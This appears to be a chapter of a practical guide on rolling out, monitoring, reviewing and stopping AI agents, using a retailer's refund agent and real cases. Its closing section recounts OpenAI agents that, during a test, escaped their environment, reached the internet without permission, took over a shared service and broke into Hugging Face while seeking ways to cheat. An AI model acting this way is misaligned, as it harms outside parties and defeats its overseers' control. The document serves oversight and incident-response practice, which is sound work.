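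T-Tech then let the system complete some sessions alone, and it did so in 45% of them. In a week-long comparison with about 15,500 customers in each group, average staff time per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139. Staff who graded the outcomes without knowing which group they came from found no statistically significant difference in quality. In a separate comparison, removing the final review cut staff time from 188 seconds to 150. Borovkov and colleagues report this as a 25% reduction, but their averages give 20%.

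T-Tech also widened use by type of request. Requests with few past examples stayed at the proposal stage. If results for one type got worse, the system went back to making proposals for that type and handled the others as before.

The experiments are good evidence that the system saved staff time, but weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. An average quality score would barely change if one customer in 5,000 lost access to an account, and Borovkov and colleagues concede that faults in rare situations can be hard to detect in combined figures. Their paper is also inconsistent about a major safeguard. One passage requires a human to approve every message to a customer, while another lets the system send messages that the critic approves.

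### Widening traffic and permissions separately

When an agent handles more traffic, it mostly makes more of the same errors. The refund agent made no serious errors in 600 test cases, which puts the upper limit on its serious error rate at 0.5%. At that rate, it would make 10 serious errors a month at 5% of traffic (2,000 conversations) and 200 at full traffic.

An agent given a new permission, such as changing delivery addresses, can make errors it could not make before. If the retailer added this permission and raised the agent's traffic in the same week, and complaints then doubled, staff wouldn't know which change to reverse.

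Firms should set the minimum sample for a new permission by the number of times the agent uses it. Suppose one conversation in 50 includes a request to change an address. A month at 5% of traffic would contain about 40 of these requests, and even if the agent handled them all correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 7%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.5% would take 600 requests without an error, or 15 months. The retailer could instead let the agent propose address changes across all its traffic while a clerk approves each one. It would then have 600 examples in less than a month, without letting the agent redirect a parcel on its own.

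*Position* (2026), a paper on using language models in business, recommends a similar order, in which firms begin with frequent, routine tasks that have clear criteria for success and later move to agents with restricted tools and a limited set of actions. Many firms already limit how much their agents do without human intervention. Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 68% of agents in business use take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

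### Why a cap limits large losses

A low average error rate can hide a rare but expensive fault. Suppose one agent wrongly refunds £30 in one conversation in 100, which costs £12,000 a month at full traffic of 40,000 conversations. Another makes this mistake in one conversation in 1,000, but once in 20,000 conversations it also wrongly refunds a business customer's entire £10,000 order. The second agent makes about a tenth as many errors, yet it loses £21,200 a month on average.

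A month at 5% of traffic probably wouldn't reveal the expensive fault. But if the retailer capped each refund at £100, the second agent's average loss would fall to £1,400, even if nobody knew about the fault.

A cap on each refund doesn't stop a thief from making many small claims, so the retailer also needs a daily limit. At 5% of traffic, the agent is expected to pay about 200 refunds a month of £30 each, or £200 a day. A daily limit of £400 allows for busy days. Even if every refund were wrongful, the agent could pay out no more than £12,000 in a 30-day month, the loss the retailer had decided it could afford. The payment software, rather than the agent's instructions, should enforce both limits.

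These limits will inconvenience some honest customers. Someone who returns a £150 coffee machine has to wait for a clerk, and after a product recall the agent might reach its daily limit by noon. If clerks approve nearly all refunds above the cap, the retailer can raise it.

Some harms need other controls. A refund cap doesn't help customers the agent wrongly refuses, so the agent's error rate still matters. The cap also doesn't limit the harm from a leaked address, so the retailer still has to prevent the agent from accessing addresses.

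### A complete gate

Suppose the agent has spent a month at 5% of traffic with capped refunds and no access to addresses. The retailer could use this gate to decide whether to move it to 25%:

| Part of the gate | What the retailer writes down |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed change | From 5% to 25% of conversations, with the same permissions |
| Version | The model, instructions and tools stay fixed; any change restarts the count |
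| Minimum sample | 2,000 conversations over at least four weeks; a clerk reads every one |
| Threshold | At most one serious error and 12 wrongful refunds; no disclosure of another customer's details |
| Decision-makers | The head of customer service and the finance manager must both sign; the operations director settles any disagreement within five working days |
| Condition for going back | Four serious errors in the first 2,000 conversations at 25%: return to 5%. Any disclosure of another customer's details: return to drafts. The shift supervisor can order either move alone |

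A serious error might be telling a customer to keep using a dangerous appliance. If the assistant makes one such error in 2,000 conversations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 0.24%. At that rate, it could make up to 24 serious errors a month at 25% of traffic and 95 at full traffic. Wrongful refunds have a separate threshold because they cost less and are more common. The retailer can afford a rate of 1%, and twelve wrongful refunds in 2,000 conversations would put the upper limit just below that.

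An agent with a true serious error rate of 0.25% would have about a 4% chance of meeting the limit on serious errors. An agent with a rate of 0.05% would still miss it about a quarter of the time, so the retailer should expect to delay some good agents and should decide beforehand whether a failed agent can be retested on a new sample. The minimum sample also prevents managers from widening use after a lucky first fortnight.

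At 25% of traffic, the agent handles 2,000 conversations in about six days, so the retailer would soon know if it had made a mistake. Under the rule for going back, the retailer would send back an agent with a 0.25% error rate about three-quarters of the time, and one with a 0.05% rate only about 2% of the time. These figures hold only if clerks notice every error. At three minutes per conversation, reading the first 2,000 would take them about 100 hours.

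The retailer can go back only if it keeps a fallback. It could return to the previous version of the agent while the developer still offers the old model, or keep enough clerks to take over. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to AI systems that learn by trial and error, full deployment comes after a firm has tested both its monitoring and its ability to restore the old system. The retailer could rehearse at 5% by switching the agent off on a quiet day and timing how long clerks take to pick up its conversations.

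Some teams prefer looser rules. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a team that uses AI agents to help build recommendation systems. The team treats its quality checks, including a threshold for live comparison tests, as conventions that engineers can depart from. This may suit a system whose worst mistake is usually a poor recommendation. A convention would be too weak for the refund agent, because a manager who has already promised savings to the board could easily waive it.

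### When models change faster than a firm can learn

Before giving the agent all its traffic, the retailer might want to show that serious errors occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This takes about 3,000 conversations without a serious error, or six and a half weeks at 5% of traffic. If the developer replaces the model every eight weeks, the agent spends about 80% of that time in the first live stage.

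A single serious error would raise the number of conversations needed to about 4,700. That would take more than ten weeks, so the model would be gone before the retailer had enough evidence. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a serious error.

The retailer could learn faster by giving the agent more traffic. At 25%, it would collect 3,000 conversations in nine days, with the same expected number of errors as in 3,000 conversations collected at a smaller share. But a smaller share limits the damage done before anyone notices a fault. If staff take a week to notice, the agent will have handled about 460 conversations at 5% of traffic, compared with 9,200 at full traffic. A firm that reads every conversation on the same day can therefore start with a larger share than one that waits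 for customers to complain.

The retailer can also *pin* the version by renting the model under its dated name. If the model then stays available for 16 months, as the original GPT-5 should, six and a half weeks is less than a tenth of that time. But the retailer would miss improvements in newer models, including better resistance to attacks, and would still have to switch eventually. National Law Review reports that the FCA found one firm that had to redesign its product when the developer retired the underlying model, and another that had designed its service not to depend on a single provider.

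The retailer may need less evidence if the agent's task is narrower. If the agent only answers questions about orders and refunds faulty goods worth less than £50, its mistakes will usually be less harmful. The retailer might then accept an upper limit of 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Establishing that limit takes 1,200 clean conversations, or about two and a half weeks, and all of them would have to stay within the narrower task.

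Replaying old cases on the new model is faster still, because the retailer can run 3,000 in a day, though clerks would need about 150 hours to read the replies. The replay can begin as soon as the developer offers the new model. But *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a paper on the computer systems that run models, warns that a version tested on past cases may not handle current ones. The retailer would therefore still need a live stage, although good replay results could justify a shorter one.

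Otherwise the retailer has to accept more uncertainty. It could move to full traffic with an upper limit of 0.24%, which could mean up to 95 serious errors a month. If each error cost at most £100, the monthly loss would be at most £9,500, which the agent's savings would easily cover. If any of them could injure someone, the retailer should keep the agent at 5% or leave those conversations to clerks, even if the next model arrives before the retailer has finished testing this one.

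Pinning the refund agent's version and capping refunds seem the best first steps, because they cost little and don't require the retailer to know the agent's error rate. The retailer can then use replay to find the common faults before the live stage begins.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, expanding who could use it separately from what they could use it for. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company first gave the model to its own staff, weeks before the launch. At the time, it was also deciding how dangerous the model was. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be unusually good at hacking.

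On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

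By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It based this on its own tests after the attack, when it knew what the safeguards had to stop.

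OpenAI released the model first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and firms that connect their own software were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By the following week, the model was available in OpenAI's products for office work and programming.

OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to demonstrate an attack. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that only a group of testers could use the model for such work at first, and that a further programme for defenders would follow. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction also prevents some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own systems.

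A few days gives OpenAI very little time to learn from its first customers. It has so many users that even a short stage can reveal fairly rare faults, but not problems that take weeks to develop. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first stage was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities, so the order of release seems to have had a purpose other than learning from customers. The clearest changes to the safeguards came before the release, after the Hugging Face attack.

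OpenAI left Astra off by default for large business customers. Their administrators can restrict it to approved websites and applications, require confirmation before important actions, and widen access later. These customers still need to plan their own stages for widening use. OpenAI says that in tests of difficult business tasks, Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data, 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the earlier model's rate, customers can't tell how often Astra would delete their data.

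### Supervised trials in UK finance

In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, financial firms try out AI systems on real customers with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that tests AI. The first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, tested for about six months. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, which began testing in April 2026. Their projects include agents that make payments, tools that explain credit scores and systems that detect money laundering.

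Some firms also run earlier stages of their own. Lloyds tried an AI financial assistant on thousands of its staff, according to Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026). Staff are easy to reach if something goes wrong, but they probably understand savings and investments better than many customers do.

The second group's tests were due to finish by the end of 2026. In *FS25/5*, its statement on the scheme, the FCA promised an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027, so there was no formal evaluation at the start of December 2026. The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice draw partly on the scheme, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), but also on the regulator's supervision of other firms. These examples can't show whether supervised trials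 prevent failures.

The evaluation may not show whether taking part in the trial reduces failures. Firms applied to join, and the FCA describes the scheme as help for firms that are ready to use AI. If participants have fewer failures than other firms, that may be because they were better prepared before the trial began.

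## Monitoring, human review and stopping a system

Once the refund agent handles every conversation, the retailer has no more planned pauses in which to check it, so staff have to notice new faults while the agent works. For each thing it measures, the retailer needs to decide in advance which reading calls for action and who will act.

### What to record and who acts on it

The retailer should keep a log of every conversation that includes the messages, the version of the model and instructions, the records the agent opened, the tools it called and any decision a clerk made. Without these, staff who discover a wrongful refund in June can't work out why the agent paid it in May. The logs will contain customers' names and complaints, so the retailer should limit who can read them and delete them on a fixed date.

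| What to measure | Example at the retailer | Reading that calls for action | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | Refunds that broke the returns policy | Ten or more in a monthly sample of 500 conversations | Head of customer service |
| Complaints | Complaints about the agent per 1,000 conversations | Twice the usual weekly rate | Head of customer service |
| Overrides | Proposals that clerks change or reject | A rise or fall of a third in a month | Finance manager, as independent reviewer |
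| Inputs | Mix of products, languages and types of complaint | A common kind of message that the tests didn't cover | The employee who writes the agent's instructions |
| Cost | Model charges and review hours per conversation | 20% above budget | Finance manager |
| Actions outside scope | Attempts to open another customer's order or exceed the refund cap | One success, or a sudden rise in blocked attempts | Shift supervisor |

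Some of these measures are easy to misread. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't entitled to has no reason to complain, so complaints reveal wrongful refusals much better than wrongful payments. If clerks override fewer proposals than last month, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading closely. The finance manager can find out which by checking a few of the proposals the clerks accepted.

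Changes in inputs and costs can give early warning of problems. If the retailer starts selling garden furniture, customers will ask about deliveries that need two people and a van, and the agent may handle these badly before anyone complains. A sudden rise in model charges may mean that the agent is repeating the same search.

### Single replies, random samples and whole sessions

A clerk who checks one reply can tell whether it is accurate and follows the policy, but she can't see a problem that builds up over several replies. Suppose a customer reports four missing parcels in a month and the agent refunds £90 each time. Each refund is below the £100 cap and each reply looks reasonable, but a clerk who saw all four together would call the courier.

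As in testing, a random sample is the best way to estimate how often the agent fails, but it will usually miss rare faults. The clerk reviewing the sample would also miss the pattern in the four refunds unless they looked up the customer's other conversations.

Reviewers can instead follow every search, record, payment and saved note that led to an agent's result. They might find that the agent opened another customer's order before giving a correct answer. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model works this way.

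People find these long records hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read a wordy list of the agent's steps, and a redesigned display helped them find errors faster. The retailer could give reviewers a one-page timeline for each customer, with payments and opened records at the top and the full log underneath. Even with this timeline, the retailer can't learn how common a fault is by reading only the sessions that look most suspicious.

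### What 500 conversations can show

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of conversations, or 40 a month. A clerk who reads 500 random conversations and never overlooks an error has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Reading 3,000 conversations would raise this to 95%, but at three minutes each it would take 150 hours instead of 25.

A sample can also miss an increase in a more common error. If 1% of conversations end in a wrongful refund, a sample of 500 contains five on average. With the trigger set at ten wrongful refunds, the retailer would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if the true rate doubled to 2%, costing another £12,000 a month, the sample would reach the trigger only about 54% of the time. Lowering the trigger to eight would raise that to about 78%, but would also increase false alarms to roughly one month in eight.

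The clerk can learn more from the same amount of reading if she knows where errors are likely. Refunds make up a tenth of conversations, or 4,000 a month. If all 40 serious errors are in these conversations, their error rate is 1%, and a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. She could spend her other 200 readings on the remaining conversations, in case the retailer is wrong about where the errors are. As with the hard test cases, she should report the two rates separately.

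### How many reviewers a firm needs

The retailer can also have software flag conversations for a person to read, such as those that mention an injury or a refund close to the cap. If it flags 10% of 40,000 monthly conversations and each takes six minutes to check against the order record, review takes 400 hours a month, or about three full-time people working 130 hours each. At £20 an hour, this costs the retailer £8,000 a month, a tenth of what the agent saves.

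*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe, because she starts to approve them without thinking. Suppose a system raises 4,000 flags and a manager budgets for one reviewer, which gives her less than two minutes per flag. All 4,000 flags together contain 95% of the serious errors, and the riskiest 1,300 contain 80%. If she spends six minutes on each of the riskiest 1,300 and catches 90% of the errors in them, she finds 72% of all serious errors. If she hurries through all 4,000 and catches half, she finds less than 48%.

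The percentages are invented, but the retailer can estimate its own by giving reviewers different workloads and comparing what they catch. If it can't pay for three people, it should flag fewer conversations and record which kinds nobody reads.

### Why people miss errors they are asked to find

Many firms rely on a person to approve what an AI system does. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT systems, 40% of European respondents said humans approved most AI-generated actions in advance. Whether this makes a system safer depends on how many errors those people catch.

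The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why human reviewers might catch few errors. She was writing about factories and aircraft, where machines did the routine work and people watched for faults. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

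Bainbridge also pointed out that firms install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. She wrote that the operator "has been given an impossible task", because if the computer processes more information than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

A clerk reading replies is more active than an operator watching a dial, but recent experiments suggest that she will miss a lot too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of each person's tasks, the code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results (39%).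 In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but this seems to have made them more vigilant only briefly. In tasks straight after a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously". For example, if the refund agent can't find a courier record, it should tell the clerk instead of writing a smooth reply without it.

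Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The researchers attribute the gap to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But the other doctors had unaltered advice on the same three cases, so that help may explain some of the gap. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

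### What makes reviewers better or worse

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. The retailer should expect its clerks to notice a wrong order number more often than a misapplied returns policy.

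Beck and colleagues also made some participants enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and these participants rejected fewer figures. The researchers see this as a danger because the extra work discouraged people from correcting the AI. But these participants also rejected fewer figures that were right, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, though it may have been too small. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

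A well-designed warning can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors. Half saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show whether the accuracy figure or the ratings contributed more to the improvement.

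Some evidence points the other way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with people at the US Military Academy and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. The trial in Pakistan is a partial exception because its participants were doctors making diagnoses, though not for real patients.

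A firm therefore has to measure its own catch rate rather than rely on one from somebody else's experiment. Each month the retailer could mix 20 replies with known errors into those its clerks review, and make sure that none reaches a customer. If the clerks catch 12, their catch rate is about 60%, although with so few cases it could be from about 36% to 81%. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially increases its failures, so the retailer should keep the number of added errors small and tell the clerks that it adds them.

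### Approval requests that people stop reading

Approving an agent's actions is harder than checking finished replies because approval requests interrupt people who are using the agent to get something else done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention.

The best figures on how often users approve an AI agent's actions come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. In August 2026, the company made automatic approval the default for most users of Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, now approves most actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate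 doesn't prove that users were careless.

A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports on its blog that Anthropic's human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% and let 116 through. Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, so independent researchers should repeat the test, though Bainbridge would have predicted the decline within a session.

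An agent's requests for approval can also leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

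A request to a clerk at the retailer should therefore describe the effect of her decision. For example, "Refund £90; fourth missing parcel this month; courier has a signature" gives her a reason to stop and think that "Approve refund?" does not.

The retailer also has to ask clerks for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI set different levels of oversight for the actions of Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The refund agent could similarly answer questions and pay small refunds on its own, ask a clerk about larger ones, and have no way to change a customer's bank details.

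A clerk's repeated approval isn't a good reason to stop asking her. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. If the retailer plans to raise the refund cap because clerks approve nearly every refund above it, the finance manager should first check a sample of those approvals herself.

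### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers can also fall behind because AI gives them more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity, measured in *pull requests*, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product.

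The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

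| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65.

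The usual signs of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures are decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, since developers would probably have reverted more changes if much more of the code had been broken.

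These measures are much weaker evidence of whether the reviews were any good. The merge rate could stay stable whether reviewers read carefully or approve everything without scrutiny. Developers revert a fault only after someone notices it, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that later proves difficult to maintain. The measures also can't show whether someone who approved a change without comment had read it carefully. However, code labelled as AI-written attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable code by the same author in the same month.

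The study covers one company that was keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output. But the pattern in review also appears in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

The company could have tested whether its remaining reviews worked by having experienced engineers check a random sample of merged changes, some that a person had reviewed and some that nobody had, and comparing how many faults they found in each group. A firm that sets a target for output should set one for review at the same time, and decide in advance which changes nobody needs to read.

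### How many firms know how to stop a system

Finding a fault does little good if nobody can stop the system. In ISACA's poll, 59% of European respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 21% said their organisation could do it within half an hour. ISACA surveyed 681 professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields between 6 and 22 February 2026.

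The 59% is a share of respondents rather than firms, and several respondents may work for the same employer. A privacy officer may not know how fast the firm's engineers could switch a system off. ISACA also sells training and qualifications in AI risk, so it could benefit from such a finding. But firms would call the people surveyed in an emergency, so their ignorance matters even where someone else knows the answer.

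In the worldwide edition of the survey, which ISACA (2026) previewed at a security conference, 56% of more than 3,400 respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system, 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

### A stopping procedure

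The retailer could write its own procedure on one page.

| Question | The retailer's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who may stop the agent? | Any shift supervisor, alone; the payment software also stops refunds at the daily limit |
| How fast? | Refunds off within five minutes, the whole agent within 15 |
| What happens to work in progress? | Finance holds unpaid refunds; IT lists open conversations and saves the logs |
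| What replaces the agent? | Clerks take over refunds; if the whole agent is off, they answer urgent messages first |
| How often does the retailer rehearse? | Every three months, once a year at a weekend, and after any change to permissions or staffing |

A supervisor should be able to stop the agent when she suspects a fault, and her manager should not blame her if she is wrong. Stopping it for an hour while she investigates costs roughly £110 in lost savings. Waiting can do far more harm, because the agent handles about 55 conversations an hour. A supervisor who acts within five minutes exposes about five more customers to the fault. If she leaves the agent running from noon on Saturday until nine on Monday, about 2,400 customers will have written in.

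Some failures happen too fast for any supervisor to respond. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for refunds. She recognised that other processes, such as flying an aircraft, have to be stabilised instead. She thought nobody should build a system if a failure would develop within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable.

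Switching off the agent's account prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. The agent may have promised a refund without paying it, or paid one without recording it, and a clerk who can't tell which could pay the customer twice. IT needs to compare the payment records with the open conversations before clerks resume them. It should also save the agent's instructions and notes as they were at the shutdown, because staff will need them to find out what went wrong. The warehouse also has to be told that the refund log is no longer being updated.

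The retailer's clerks can answer only about 200 of the 1,300 daily conversations. If the whole agent stops, about 1,100 customers a day go without a reply, and after three days the backlog equals more than 16 days of the clerks' work. Only about 130 conversations a day involve refunds, so if IT builds a separate switch for refunds, the clerks can handle all of those conversations while the agent keeps answering questions about orders. For a fault that affects everything, such as leaked addresses, the retailer needs either the previous version of the agent to fall back on or a contract with an agency that can supply trained staff within a day.

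People also need time to take over. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A clerk who takes over 50 unfinished conversations has had no such preparation, so the agent's software should keep a short summary of each open case that she can read without the agent.

A rehearsal should start with a realistic warning rather than an instruction to press the switch, and the retailer should measure the time from that warning to the agent's last action. The supervisor who works on Saturdays should carry it out, rather than the engineer who built the switch, because the engineer already knows where the switch is. The supervisor may find that her login lacks the necessary permission, or that a second copy of the agent is running under another account.

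## Learning from incidents

Stopping the refund agent ends the immediate harm, but the retailer still has to find out what happened and make a repeat less likely. It can't start until it knows something went wrong, and firms sometimes learn what their AI systems have done after everyone else.

### Seven steps after an incident

Suppose a customer complains that the agent told him to keep using a heater that the retailer had recalled as a fire risk. The retailer would take seven steps:

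1. Contain the harm. The shift supervisor stops the agent from answering questions about heaters, or switches it off if the software can't block one topic.
2. Preserve the records. IT saves the conversations, the version of the model and instructions, and the product list the agent was reading, before anyone corrects them.
3. Tell the people affected. Staff search the logs for every conversation about the heater and warn those customers the same day.
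4. Reconstruct the sequence. The safety team announced the recall on Monday and the website changed that afternoon, but on Thursday the agent was still reading last week's product list.
5. Find the organisational cause. The safety team emails recalls to a fixed list of staff, and nobody had added the person who maintains the agent's product list.
6. Change a test or control. IT blocks the agent from advising on any recalled product, and the reviewer adds recalled products to the tests before release.
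7. Check that the change works. Staff invent a recall in a copy of the system and time how long the agent takes to stop recommending the product.

The steps overlap. The retailer should warn customers before it knows the cause, because a heater could start a fire while staff are still reading logs.

Staff can easily stop too early when they look for the cause. If they conclude only that the agent gave a wrong answer, they will add an instruction about heaters, which won't prevent the agent from recommending a recalled toaster. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into faults in the system itself, such as its training data; problems in its context, such as hidden instructions in a message; and errors in handling the task, such as misreading a request. To tell them apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documents about the system and details of its tools. Here the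 logs would show that the agent read its product list correctly and that the list was out of date, so a better model would probably have given the same answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

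Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

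On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI picked up unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files they had preserved, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the login details. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. The same outside account also appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

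OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn what its agents had done. It found out from an alert about something else and from records the victim had kept.

OpenAI had earlier chances to find out, as OpenAI's technical report describes:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The team's observation didn't reach the leaders who later needed it |
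| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of a shared software service | Responders took the service offline, saved its data and blocked the known route |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | OpenAI restarted the tests |

On 8 July, agents reached the internet by a different route.

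Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely accepts this, saying that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident and that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. Two groups of staff had already seen the agents' message exchange, but the leaders who handled the response on 5 July didn't know about it or understand its significance.

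OpenAI also hadn't run its monitors on these tests, although they read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim with hindsight.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI graded the June alert as that severe, the new rule would make pausing the test the default, whereas the on-call staff in June seem to have needed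 a reason to stop it.

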